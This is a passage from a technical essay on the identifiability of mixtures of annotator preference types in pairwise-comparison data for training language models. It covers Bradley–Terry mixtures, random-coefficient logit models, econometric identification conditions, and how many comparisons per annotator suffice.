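The product xy is the only nonlinear term. Dividing each equation by its pᵢ gives xy the same coefficient in every equation, so subtracting one equation from another removes it. Comparisons with three of the old responses therefore leave two linear equations in x and y. These have one solution unless their lines are parallel or identical, which happens only on a set of measure zero. The same argument then applies to the seventh response and each one after it.

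Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for data in which annotators compare every pair, but this step uses only three comparisons of each new response. The argument therefore also works when annotators compare all ten pairs among five responses and then compare each further response with just three of those five. For 20 responses, that means 55 pairs instead of 190.

Comparing a new response with two others is not always enough to recover each type's reward for it. Suppose that the two types are equally common and agree on the rewards of responses 1 and 2, and that annotators compare the new response only with those two. If the types swap their rewards for the new response, neither win rate changes. The two solutions remain distinct when the shares or rewards change slightly, so this ambiguity affects more than a set of measure zero. The problem is worse for a response that annotators compare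 with only one other, since there is one equation for two unknown rewards.

There seems to be no published general result on which incomplete sets of pairs suffice. With five responses, the win rates for nine of the ten pairs would give nine equations in nine unknowns, but such a system can still have several separate solutions.

### When the analyst knows the shares

If a developer knows from a separate survey that the types make up 70% and 30% of the population, there is one fewer unknown. Five responses then give ten equations for eight unknowns, and four responses give six equations for six unknowns.

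Zhang and colleagues prove generic identifiability for shares of 0.7 and 0.3 with five or more responses. Here they count all solutions to the polynomial equations, including false ones. For almost all populations there are three, but in two of these, one type gives zero strength to every response except the first. Real strengths are positive, so only the true population remains. Swapping the types' names does not give another solution here, because the types have different known shares.

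They report that the same procedure can check other shares. The theorem for unknown shares already implies that the population is generically identifiable for almost every known share. But it does not establish this for a particular share such as 0.7, because the populations with exactly that share form a set of measure zero.

The proof for unknown shares excludes w = 0.5, so it does not guarantee identifiability for populations that split exactly in half, though they may still be identifiable. With known shares and four responses, the count allows identifiability, but Zhang and colleagues do not prove it.

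### How exceptional are the exceptions?

Zhang and colleagues give an example with infinitely many solutions. All responses except 1 and 2 have strength 1. In one population, half of the annotators give responses 1 and 2 a strength of t, and the other half give both a strength of 1/t. In another population, half of the annotators give response 1 a strength of t and response 2 a strength of 1/t, while the other half do the reverse. For t = 3, the first population is split over whether responses 1 and 2 are both good or both bad, and the second is split over which of them is good. Every win rate is 1/2 in both populations for every positive t.

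Populations like these occupy few dimensions. With five responses, the space of all two-type populations has nine dimensions. Populations with opposite types occupy only five, because four rewards and one share describe them completely. Populations in which one type is indifferent also occupy five, for the same reason. If each type has equal rewards for all responses except one, and that one is the same for both types, the populations occupy three.

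Zhang and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume that such special cases do not arise in practice. Allman and colleagues argue for the same view of hidden-class models in general. They point out that statisticians had long used mixtures of yes-or-no variables, for example to identify bacteria, even though those models are not strictly identifiable. Generic identifiability explains why the estimates could still be meaningful, provided the parameters come from a continuous distribution.

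But a common kind of carelessness can put a population of annotators exactly in the exceptional set, without any unlikely coincidence between two groups' tastes. Suppose everyone has the same reward function r but clicks at random on 10% of comparisons. The win rates are the same as if 10% of annotators were indifferent and the rest always followed r. They are also the same as if nobody clicked at random but 5% had reward −r and the other 95% had r. So even with exact win rates on any number of responses, a developer could not tell occasional carelessness from a small minority with opposite preferences.

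If there are two real types and everybody sometimes clicks at random, the win rates are those of a three-type mixture in which the third type is indifferent. The theorem does not cover that case, or annotators whose choice probabilities follow a different curve. Fang and colleagues list several alternatives to Bradley–Terry, including the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution. Under any such alternative the equations would be different, and solving the Bradley–Terry equations could produce types that match no real annotators. If the win rates were exact, the spare equation might reveal the mistake, but not whether the cause was a wrong curve or more than two types.

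An analyst can check a particular population directly instead of relying on a result that holds for almost all populations. Counting the solutions of the equations at that population's parameters, as in the test above, would show whether another two-type population has exactly the same win rates.

### Three or more types

The parameter count requires at least seven responses for three types, but nobody appears to have proved that seven, or any larger number, is enough. The September 2026 survey by Fang and colleagues reports only the two-type theorem for pairwise comparisons and notes that many more identifiability problems remain open.

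Zhang and colleagues say their method could in principle handle more types, but they leave this to future work. Three types and seven responses give 21 equations in 20 unknowns. The types can be relabeled in six ways, so the extension would require finding a good test population with exactly six solutions.

The main obstacle is probably the size of the calculation. A Gröbner basis that identifies bad test points has to treat both the true parameters and the unknowns as symbols. The published code uses 25 symbols for two types. Three types would need at least 40, one for each of the 20 unknowns and 20 true parameters, and the computation required can rise steeply with the number of symbols.

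Adding more responses afterwards looks easier. With three types, the equations for a new response with unknown strengths x, y and z involve only x, y, z, xy, xz, yz and xyz. Comparing it with seven old responses would give seven linear equations in these seven quantities, which would normally have one solution. With four types there are 15 such quantities, so this method would need 15 old responses, even though nine responses in total are the fewest that give at least as many win rates as unknowns.

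A mixture of K types cannot be even generically identifiable from 2K or fewer responses, because there are too few win rates. With five responses, a developer has one more equation than unknowns for two types, but four fewer for three.

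## Rewards that are linear in known features

The two-type theorem of Zhang and colleagues treats each response as a separate item, so knowing an annotator's reward for one response doesn't help predict their reward for another. But developers can often measure features of a response, such as its length or formality, and they may assume that an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of these features. For example, an annotator with a weight of 2 on length and −1 on formality likes long, casual answers.

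Write ψ(i) for the list of features of response i and b for an annotator's list of weights. The reward is b · ψ(i), which is each weight times its feature, added up. If two responses differ in their features by z = ψ(i) − ψ(j), the annotator picks i with probability σ(b · z). The win rate is

p(z) = the average of σ(b · z) over all annotators.

The unknown is now the distribution of weight vectors in the population, which may be a short list of types or a continuous spread. Economists call this model the random-coefficient logit. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) traces it to two 1980 studies of the American car market and applies it to annotators who weigh relevance, informativeness and style differently. MixDPO, a recent method for training language models on comparisons, uses a related idea. According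 to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), it averages over a learned distribution of how sensitive people's preferences are.

Under this model, two pairs with the same feature difference z have the same win rate p(z), even if they come from different prompts. A developer with only two responses per prompt can therefore pool prompts and observe p(z) at many values of z. The earlier model is a special case in which each response has its own yes-or-no feature, but then z takes only a few values and never comes close to zero.

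### A tie on every pair

Chidambaram and colleagues show in Lemma 4.1 that one comparison from each of infinitely many annotators does not always determine the distribution of weights. In their example, half of the annotators have weights b and the other half have weights −b.

Because rewards are linear, reversing the weights reverses every reward gap. The two halves are therefore opposite types of equal size, which cancel as before, and the win rate is

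0.5σ(b · z) + 0.5(1 − σ(b · z)) = 0.5

for every pair. The vector b has dropped out. A population divided over length therefore has the same win rates as one divided over formality.

(The published proof gives "β vs. −β" as the distributions that the data can't separate. Swapping b and −b in an even split gives back the same population, so the counterexample really needs two different choices of b. This doesn't affect the lemma.)

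The lemma concerns one special kind of population, but Chidambaram and colleagues conclude much more broadly that binary comparisons are "fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse user preferences, regardless of dataset size". They recommend asking annotators to choose among three responses instead. In their definition of identification, they also treat strict identifiability as equivalent to the identifiability of the one true population, but the lemma rules out only strict identifiability.

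### What binary comparisons do reveal

The symmetry behind the lemma also shows exactly what single comparisons can recover. The full result does not seem to have been published for logistic noise, so the steps are worth checking.

Subtract one half from the logistic function. The result, σ(x) − 1/2, is an odd function, meaning that reversing the sign of x reverses the sign of the result. If w(b) is the share of annotators with weights b, the win rate is therefore

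p(z) = 1/2 + the sum of [w(b) − w(−b)] · [σ(b · z) − 1/2],

where the sum takes one vector from each mirror-image pair b and −b. The population enters only through the excesses w(b) − w(−b). Annotators with zero weights are their own mirror images and contribute nothing.

It remains to show that the win rates determine all of the excesses. Suppose that the weights are bounded and that z takes every value in some region around zero. Near zero, the logistic function has the power series

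σ(x) = 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480 − …

Only odd powers appear, and none of the odd powers is missing. With a single feature, averaging over annotators gives

p(z) = 1/2 + m₁z/4 − m₃z³/48 + m₅z⁵/480 − …,

where m₁ is the average weight, m₃ the average cubed weight, and so on. An analyst who knows the curve p(z) near zero knows each of its coefficients, and so all the odd moments m₁, m₃, m₅ and onwards. The even moments, such as the average squared weight, never enter. With several features, the same argument applies along every direction of z.

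The odd moments determine the excesses. For any b, the excess of −b is minus the excess of b, so the even moments are zero. Knowing the odd moments therefore means knowing all the moments, and these determine a distribution with bounded weights, even one with negative entries.

The last step is to recover the population from the excesses. If no type has an opposite and nobody is indifferent, each type's excess equals its share. The positive excesses then add up to 1, so no other types can be present. No other population with bounded weights fits the win rates, and the analyst doesn't need to know the number of types in advance.

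If the positive excesses add up to less than 1, say 0.2, the remaining 80% of annotators can have any weights that balance out. In the earlier 60/40 population, these annotators could be indifferent, split evenly over r, or split evenly over some other feature that r ignores. The average squared weight has no upper limit, because the opposing weights of the two balanced camps can be arbitrarily large.

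This improves considerably on separate rewards for each response, where nobody appears to have proved anything for three or more types. It also limits the effect of careless answers. If everybody clicks at random on 10% of comparisons, the positive excesses add up to 0.9. The developer can still recover the real types and their relative sizes if no two types are opposites, and only the remaining tenth is ambiguous.

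### How far the broad conclusion holds

For a finite list of types, then, the claim that binary comparisons are insufficient at any sample size is too strong. When the features vary freely around zero, the claim is true if and only if some types are exact opposites or indifferent. Two types chosen at random are unlikely to be exact opposites, because every weight in one would have to be the negative of the corresponding weight in the other. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey that discusses the same work, more cautiously states that pairwise comparisons "can be insufficient".

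An experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues contains both cases. They simulated annotators who chose between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Each annotator had one of three personalities, represented by a vector of weights on five traits. P1 has weights (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), P2 has the opposite weights, and P3 has weights (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). P1 and P2 each make up 30% of the population, so they cancel, leaving the 40% with P3 as the only positive excess. Single comparisons should therefore reveal P3 but nothing about P1 or P2.

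The table shows how often the trained models agreed with each personality's choices. The middle two rows come from a method that sorts annotators into types during training.

| Training | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, pairs | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| Several models, pairs | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| Several models, choices among three | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| Types known | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

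Models trained on pairs score close to chance on P1 and P2, but not far below the known-types result on P3. Choices among three improve the scores for the opposed personalities, P1 and P2, but not for P3, although they do improve P3's reward margin. This pattern fits the mirror-image argument, but the evidence is only suggestive. Each phrase scores −1, 0 or 1 on a single trait, so the feature differences don't vary freely. Each personality's score also comes from whichever trained model suits it best, which can lift the score above 50% by luck.

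The broad conclusion is stronger if weights vary continuously. Suppose there is one feature, with weights that follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. About 16% of annotators have negative weights, and each can be paired with an annotator whose weight is positive and the same size. The paired weights have opposite effects that cancel, so an analyst can replace the weights of about 32% of the population with any others that are symmetric about zero without changing any win rate. Every normal distribution overlaps with its mirror image in this way, so this ambiguity is not an exception when weights are normally distributed.

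An analyst who assumes a normal distribution can still solve for its mean and variance, unless the mean is zero. For a normal distribution with variance σ², m₃ = m₁³ + 3m₁σ², so m₁ and m₃ together give the variance. But this answer depends on the assumption of normality, because the same win rates would also fit a population in which nobody has a negative weight and 32% are indifferent.

### The half-space condition

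Econometricians encountered the mirror-image problem long before RLHF. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of a Binary Choice Model with Random Coefficients*, Ichimura and Thompson (1993) studied people who choose between two options according to weighted features plus noise. They made no assumption about the distribution of the noise. Only the direction of the weights then matters, since multiplying all of a person's weights and noise by the same positive number doesn't change any choice.

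The distribution of directions is not identifiable if every direction has at least some minimum density. The proof moves equal amounts of density from both directions in some opposite pairs to both directions in other opposite pairs, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. This is the same rearrangement used earlier for balanced camps.

They also gave a condition that removes the ambiguity. The published version, *Maximum likelihood estimation of a binary choice model with random coefficients* (1998), states the general result that the distribution is identifiable if all the weight vectors, including the random term, lie in one half of the sphere of directions. Logistic noise can take any size and either sign, so in that case the condition means that some change in the features would please every annotator. No two annotators can then have opposite preferences, since a change that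 pleases one would displease the other.

The 1993 paper proves an illustrative case in which everyone likes a discount, so each person's weights can be scaled to make the weight on the discount 1. If the other features of the two options stay fixed while the discount on the first rises from a large negative value to a large positive one, the share of people who choose the first option rises from 0 to 1. The rate at which this share rises shows how the population values the other features. Repeating the procedure for every combination of the other features gives the whole distribution of weights.

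Gautier and Kitamura (2013), in *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models*, turned the result into a formula. They split the density f of the weights into an even part, [f(b) + f(−b)]/2, and an odd part, [f(b) − f(−b)]/2. Choice probabilities depend only on the odd part. Under the half-space condition, f(b) is twice the odd part wherever the odd part is positive, and zero elsewhere. Keeping the positive excesses likewise recovers the distribution of weights in the logistic model. Gautier and Kitamura also note that the half-space condition is testable, because it fixes the integral of the odd part over some half of the sphere.

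The half-space condition is stronger than necessary. *Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model* (Gautier and Le Pennec, 2011) requires only that f(b)f(−b) = 0 almost everywhere, so a direction and its opposite cannot both have positive density. This is the closest published parallel to the condition that no two types are opposites.

Suppose, for example, that annotators split equally into three types, whose weights on length and formality are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The weights add up to zero, so no change in the features can raise the reward for all three types, and the half-space condition fails. But single comparisons still identify all three types, because none is the opposite of another. A response that is one unit longer than another and equally formal wins 47.3% of comparisons, while with balanced camps it would win 50%.

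Types with weights b and −0.9b violate both of the econometric conditions because they point in opposite directions. Under the logistic model, exact win rates would still identify them because the weights are not exact opposites. This result depends entirely on the logistic curve being correct, since only the known shape of the noise distinguishes strong preferences from weak ones.

The econometric papers also require more variation in the features. Ichimura and Thompson, like Gautier and Kitamura, require feature differences of every size and direction, which rules out yes-or-no features and features with a limited range. *Nonparametric classes for identification in random coefficients models* (2021) allows limited variation but places further restrictions on the weights. With logistic noise and bounded weights, feature differences in a small region around zero are enough, because a power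 series near zero determines the entire curve.

Gautier and Kitamura consider the half-space condition reasonable in many economic applications because a price, for example, affects everyone in the same direction. It is less clear that annotators of language models satisfy the condition, since they don't all prefer longer or more formal responses. Factual accuracy might affect all annotators' choices in the same direction, if a developer can measure it.

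### The average weights

If features vary freely around zero, all populations with the same win rates have the same average weight vector. This holds even when opposed or indifferent annotators make the distribution of weights ambiguous, because balanced opposing camps contribute nothing to the average.

The average is also the easiest quantity to read off the data. For small z, the power series gives

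p(z) ≈ 1/2 + (average of b) · z / 4.

The slope of the win rate at a tie is a quarter of the average weight. With several features, an analyst needs nearly tied pairs that differ in as many independent directions as there are features to recover the average weight on each one.

Suppose 70% of annotators mildly prefer short answers, with a weight of −1 on length, and 30% strongly prefer long ones, with a weight of 4. The average weight is 0.5, so longer answers have a higher average reward. The last column gives an estimate of this average, 4(p − 1/2)/z.

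| Difference in length | Win rate of the longer answer | Estimated average weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.529 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.483 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.383 | −0.23 |

Longer answers win most comparisons when the difference in length is small and lose most when it is large. At a difference of 2, the minority already chooses the longer answer almost every time, so the win rate doesn't reflect how much stronger its preference is. A developer who collected only pairs with a difference of 2 and fitted a single reward function would get a weight of −0.24 and train the model towards short answers.

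This is consistent with the impossibility result of Shirali and colleagues for average rewards, because their result allows any rewards on the responses at hand. Recovering the average requires stronger assumptions, each of which can fail. Shirali and colleagues credit earlier versions of their result to Siththaranjan and others and to Procaccia and others.

Rewards must be linear in features that the developer can measure. If annotators like length up to a point and then dislike it, comparisons of short answers reveal only the average preference among short answers. Without linearity, the developer could collect comparisons at every step along a chain of closely spaced responses from a short answer to a long one, since the average reward gaps along the chain add up to the average gap between its ends.

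The noise must be logistic, at least near a tie, though some departures from this are harmless. If everyone clicks at random 10% of the time, the estimated average shrinks by 10% but keeps its direction. Replacing the logistic curve with a normal one would only change the factor of 4. It would be worse if annotators can't notice small differences and choose at random, because the slope at zero would then be zero, however much they care about larger differences.

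Finally, the pairs must be close even for the annotators with the strongest preferences, and each close pair provides little information. In the example, estimating the average weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 40,000 comparisons at a difference of 0.1. Halving the difference quadruples that number. At a difference of 0.5, the same standard error takes only 1,600 comparisons, but the estimate is off by 0.27.

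### Mixtures of logistic regressions

With a finite number of types, the model is a mixture of logistic regressions, in which each type's weights are its regression coefficients. Statisticians usually include an intercept, which in preference data would represent a tendency to pick whichever response comes first.

Auder, Gassiat and Loum prove in *Least squares moment identification of binary regression mixture models* that a mixture can be identified from one yes-or-no answer per person. They assume that the features follow a normal distribution and that the types' weight vectors are linearly independent, so that no vector is a weighted sum of the others. Averages of the answer multiplied by up to three features then determine the number of types, their shares and their weights. The proof is general for a normal noise curve but covers only sufficiently small weights and intercepts for logistic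 noise. Their numerical checks suggest that the logistic result holds at least up to a size of 8.

Linear independence excludes opposite and indifferent types. It also allows no more types than features, so their theorem doesn't cover the example with three types and two features, but the mirror-image argument does. Their theorem shows that single binary answers can sometimes reveal hidden types.

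Older results rely on repeated answers. *Identifiability of finite mixtures of logistic regression models* (Follmann and Lambert, 1991) lets only the intercept differ between types. Grün and Leisch (2008) summarise one of the 1991 paper's results in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Multinomial Logit Models*. Such a mixture of S types is identifiable if the features are not redundant and somebody gives at least 2S − 1 answers at the same feature values, or at least three answers when there are two types.

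Grün and Leisch extend this to types that differ in all their coefficients. They still require 2S − 1 answers, and they also require enough variety in the feature values. These conditions are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so the theorem doesn't prove that single answers must fail. Their example of failure has two equally large types, one with intercept −2 and slope 4 and the other with intercept 2 and slope −4. These types are exact opposites, so the example fails for the same reason as the population in Lemma 4.1, which came much later.

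The illustration also shows why repeated answers may not be enough without varied features. Grün and Leisch simulated people who each gave ten answers at one value of a feature, either 0 or 1. The two types have log-odds of −2 and 2 at 0, and of 2 and −2 at 1. Nobody answered at both values, so the data don't determine which group at 0 belongs with which group at 1. Two types with constant log-odds of −2 and 2 fit equally well, and the estimates split between the two solutions. The second solution disappeared when the feature took five values instead of two, because only the true pairing then puts each type's log-odds on a straight line.

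## Several comparisons from the same annotator

Grün and Leisch's figure of 2S − 1 answers comes from an older problem, in which each person answers one yes-or-no question several times. A developer could copy that design by showing annotators the same pair of responses repeatedly, but asking each annotator different questions is often cheaper. Two answers per annotator can then be enough to identify two types, and three are usually enough for any number of types if the questions come from a large pool. These figures assume that an annotator's answers are independent given the annotator's type.

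### The same question twice

With wins and losses again coded as +1 and −1, suppose that an annotator's average answer to a question is m. If the annotator answers twice independently, the product of the two answers is m² on average. Across the population, the average product is therefore the average of m². Subtracting the square of the overall average μ leaves the variance of m, which is the measure of lasting disagreement τ:

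τ = (average product of an annotator's two answers) − μ².

The right-hand side is the covariance of the two answers. Saravanan and colleagues use this identity to recover τ from repeated questions. The identity also explains why the two disagreement rates differ by τ/2. The product of two answers is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so the disagreement rate is half of 1 minus the average product. The average product is μ² + τ when both answers come from one annotator and μ² when they come from two.

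For a pair that annotators with reward r decide the same way nine times in ten, the average product is 0.64 in the 60/40 population with opposite camps and 0.128 in the 20/80 population with an indifferent majority. Subtracting μ², which is 0.0256 in both, gives the earlier values of τ, 0.61 and 0.10.

The identity holds without assuming the Bradley–Terry model or a finite number of types. It doesn't help determine α, the share of hidden non-answers. An abstain button reveals α directly, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both repeats and the button to determine μ, τ and α. In their simulation, a rule that used repeats without the button identified the cases that needed personalisation but not those that needed further questions.

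τ does not determine the types either. Suppose half of the annotators choose the short answer over the long one 97.2% of the time, and the other half choose it 18.8% of the time. This population has the same μ and τ as the 60/40 one, so two answers per annotator to this question are not enough to distinguish the two populations.

### The same question 2K − 1 times

*Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) explains how many repeats are necessary. If each annotator answers a question N times, the useful information is the number of times they chose the first response, from 0 to N. The shares of annotators with each of these N + 1 counts add up to 1, so they supply N equations. K types have K win probabilities and K − 1 free mixing weights, so N must be at least 2K − 1.

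This number, 2K − 1, is also sufficient if all K types have different win probabilities. *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* (Teicher, 1963) included results on binomial mixtures, as this model is called in statistics. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) credits W. R. Blischke with showing in 1964 that 2K − 1 answers are necessary and sufficient.

With two types of annotator, three comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the mixture. The table shows how often annotators would choose the short answer in the two populations that two comparisons per annotator could not distinguish.

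| Times short was chosen | 60/40 population | 50/50 population |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 15.7% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 18.7% |
| 0 | 29.2% | 26.8% |

To recover the types from the first column, let q₁ be the probability that an annotator's first answer is "short", q₂ the probability that the first two answers are both "short", and q₃ the probability that all three are. The data give q₁ = 0.58, q₂ = 0.49 and q₃ = 0.4378. These are the population averages of u, u² and u³, where u is an individual annotator's probability of choosing the short answer.

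There are only two possible values of u, so both solve a quadratic equation u² = Au − B. Averaging this equation over the population, and averaging it again after multiplying by u, gives

0.49 = 0.58A − B

0.4378 = 0.49A − 0.58B.

The solution is A = 1 and B = 0.09, and the equation u² = u − 0.09 has the roots 0.9 and 0.1. Since the average of u is 0.58, the type with a win probability of 0.9 makes up 60% of the population. This is the method of moments, which Blischke (1962) applied to this model in *Moment Estimators for the Parameters of a Mixture of Two Binomial Distributions*.

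The general proof takes two populations of K types that have the same averages of u, u², and so on up to u^(2K − 1). Subtracting one population from the other leaves at most 2K win probabilities, each with a positive or negative coefficient. The matching averages, together with shares that add up to 1, give 2K linear equations. These force every coefficient to be zero, so the populations are identical. With one answer fewer, there are only 2K − 1 equations, and a non-zero solution exists. Its signs alternate from one win probability to the next, as in Zhao and Xia's construction, so it gives two different populations of K types each.

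Recruiting more annotators does not make up for having too few answers from each. *Mixtures of Experts Models* simulates two types with win probabilities of 0.269 and 0.818. With 100 people giving five answers each, the estimates clustered around the true values. With 250 people giving two answers each, also 500 answers in total, the estimates spread out along curves of equally good solutions.

The same arithmetic applies when a language model does the labelling. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives the same minimum of three repeats for yes-or-no judgments of items whose true class is hidden. It determines which of the two groups is the positive class by assuming that the two error rates sum to less than 1.

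Asking each annotator 2K times instead of 2K − 1 removes the need to know the number of types in advance. In the 60/40 population, four answers per annotator determine the average of (u − 0.9)²(u − 0.1)², because the product expands into powers of u up to the fourth. This average is zero and the product is never negative, so every annotator must have a win probability of 0.9 or 0.1, and so no population with more types or a continuous spread of preferences can fit the data.

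However, repeating one question reveals only the groups that differ on that question, so types that agree on it look like one type. If a developer repeats a second question with different annotators, they also have to match the groups across the two questions, a difficulty that Grün and Leisch described. Unequal shares help, since a group of 60% on one question must be the group of 60% on the other, but two equal halves could match either way.

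### Two different questions

Putting different questions to the same annotator solves the matching problem, if the developer chooses the right questions. Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, repeat an example with four responses and two equally common types whose members never make mistakes:

| | First type's ranking | Second type's ranking |
|---|---|---|
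| First population | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
| Second population | b, a, c, d | a, b, d, c |

Suppose that everyone in two populations ranks responses a and b above c and d. In the first population, people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, while in the second they prefer d to c. Annotators who see only three of the four responses give the same distribution of answers in both populations, even if they rank all three. But if each annotator compares a with b and c with d, the two answers are enough to tell the populations apart.

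The covariance between answers to different questions measures this kind of link. For two types, let d₁ be the difference between the types' average answers to question 1, d₂ the difference on question 2, and w the share of the first type. The covariance is

C₁₂ = w(1 − w)d₁d₂.

If only one type exists, the covariance is zero. The covariance can therefore distinguish the three populations with identical win rates in the earlier example about careless annotators. Take two pairs on which annotators with reward r have an average answer of 0.8. If everyone has reward r and clicks at random on 10% of comparisons, the covariance is 0. If 10% of annotators are indifferent, it is 0.058, and if 5% have the opposite reward, it is 0.122.

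With three questions, the ratio of C₁₃ to C₂₃ equals the ratio of d₁ to d₂. The covariances therefore show which questions the types differ on most, and in which direction, but not how large the differences are, because the mixing weight w is still unknown. A small minority with very different preferences can produce the same covariances as a larger minority whose preferences differ less.

Two answers are too few in a general model of hidden types. Allman and colleagues cite Joseph Kruskal's observation that a two-way table of answers from two or more hidden classes does not have a unique decomposition. The Bradley–Terry model is less general, which helps with identifiability.

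### How three responses supply the missing equation

The following derivation appears to be unpublished, so I give every step. Three questions compare the short response with the medium one, the medium with the long, and the long with the short. Each annotator answers two of them. A type's average answers to the three questions are x₁, x₂ and x₃, scaled so that a win probability of 0.75 gives x = 0.5.

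The reward gaps around the circle add up to zero, so the odds multiply to 1:

(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃) = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃).

Multiplying out and cancelling gives

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ = 0.

This holds for every Bradley–Terry type, so it also holds on average. If μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ are the population's average answers, the average of x₁x₂x₃ must be −(μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃). A developer can therefore calculate the average of this triple product from the win rates alone, which would normally require three answers from each annotator.

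Now let T be the average of (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂)(x₃ − μ₃), a three-question version of the covariance. Expanding the product gives T in terms of known quantities:

T = −(μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃) − μ₁C₂₃ − μ₂C₁₃ − μ₃C₁₂ − μ₁μ₂μ₃.

For two types, T also equals w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)d₁d₂d₃. Squaring it and dividing by the three covariances removes the unknown differences:

T² / (C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃) = (1 − 2w)² / (w(1 − w)).

If R is the left-hand side, then w(1 − w) = 1/(4 + R). This determines the sizes of the two types, and the remaining parameters then follow.

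The 60/40 population of short-lovers and long-lovers provides a check. Its average answers are 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and its covariances are C₁₂ = 0.06, C₁₃ = −0.12 and C₂₃ = −0.12. The formula for T gives 0.012, so R = 0.000144/0.000864 = 1/6 and w(1 − w) = 0.24, which gives shares of 60% and 40%. The covariances then give differences of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 between the types, and the sign of T shows that the larger type likes short answers more. The larger type's average answers are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which correspond to the win probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 that the example started from.

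The 50/50 population with the same win rates has the same C₁₂, but its C₁₃ is −0.15 and its C₂₃ is −0.10. The method also returns the correct shares of 30% and 70% when applied to the first three responses in the test population of Zhang and colleagues.

There are six observed numbers (three averages and three covariances) and five unknowns. Each step of the calculation has only one answer, so the solution is unique apart from the names of the types. The extra equation provides a check on the model, because the calculation of w uses the Bradley–Terry relation only on average, while each of the two recovered types must also satisfy it separately.

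The method's one explicit condition is that the two types have different win probabilities on all three pairs. Opposite types meet it unless they are indifferent about some pair, so two answers per annotator can identify populations that single comparisons cannot. The condition fails if both types have the same average answer c to the third question. If c is not zero, averaging the Bradley–Terry relation gives the average of x₁x₂ from the win rates alone, so the second answer adds nothing. If c is zero, the first two questions are in effect the same question with the responses reversed, and asking one question twice is not enough to identify the population.

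The derivation covers only two types. It also relies on the logistic curve, since a different curve would give a different relation around the circle.

### Three questions, or three batches of questions

A third answer removes the need for the Bradley–Terry relation and allows more types. Suppose every annotator answers three questions, or three batches of questions. Each type then has a list of probabilities for each batch, with one entry for every possible set of answers. As with two questions, the probability of any combination of answers is a sum with one term per type, but each term is now the type's share times three probabilities, one from each batch.

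With two batches, these probabilities form a matrix, which can be written as a sum of K products in many ways. One can mix the types' lists for the first batch and compensate by changing the lists for the second. A third batch normally rules this out, because any mixing would also have to fit how the matrix changes with the third set of answers.

Kruskal's theorem, as Allman and colleagues present it, gives an exact condition. For each batch, find the largest number I such that any I of the types have linearly independent lists. If the three values satisfy

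I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2K + 2,

then the joint probabilities determine the types and their shares, apart from the types' names.

A single question has two possible answers, so I is at most 2, and it is 2 if all the types have different win probabilities. Three single questions therefore give a sum of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which is enough for two types, as in the example of three repeats solved above.

For more types, the batches have to be larger. A batch of ⌈log₂ K⌉ questions (the logarithm rounded up) has at least K possible sets of answers, so the lists of K types are usually independent. Two such batches and one extra question give K + K + 2, exactly what the theorem requires. Allman and colleagues conclude that

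2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1

different questions identify almost every population of K types. This remains true if the shares are fixed in advance, for instance at half and half.

| Types | Different questions, almost all populations | One question repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | 15 |
| 16 | 9 | 31 |

For two, three and four types, the numbers in the middle column are the smallest possible if the win probabilities are unrestricted. Counting unknowns rules out two questions for two types and four questions for four types. Goodman's example rules out four questions for three types, which the count allows. For more than four types, Allman and colleagues think a smaller multiple of log₂ K is probably enough.

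The result for unrestricted win probabilities also holds for almost all Bradley–Terry rewards if no batch contains a full circle of comparisons. Kruskal's condition applies to each batch separately, and the win probabilities within such a batch can take any values. If a batch does contain a circle, its Bradley–Terry win probabilities satisfy an extra equation, as in the last derivation, and have measure zero among all possible win probabilities. A result for almost all populations might then exclude every Bradley–Terry population. Batches of one or two pairs can't contain a circle, so this restriction matters only with five or more types.

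Repeating a question requires many answers because it is a special case that a result for almost all populations can ignore. If K types have different win probabilities on one question, their lists of outcome probabilities for K − 1 repeats are linearly independent, so batches of K − 1, K − 1 and 1 repeats also meet Kruskal's condition. These batches total the classical 2K − 1 answers.

The same number applies when the questions differ. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali, 2018) proves that 2K − 1 questions identify every population of K types if no two types have the same win probability on any of these questions, and that 2K − 2 such questions are not always enough. Its motivation was population genetics, where most of the measured variables have exactly the same distribution in every group. A developer faces a similar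 problem if all types have the same win probability on most pairs of responses, because those questions don't count towards the 2K − 1.

A developer can also repeat several questions. *Modeling Missing at Random Neuropsychological Test Scores* (2023) states that 2⌈log₁₊ₙ K⌉ + 1 questions are enough for K types if each person answers every question at least N times (the base of the logarithm is 1 + N). For four types, three questions answered three times each would be enough. Each annotator would then give nine answers, compared with five if every question were asked once, so repeats reduce the number of different questions needed but don't save annotators time.

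### Three answers from a large pool

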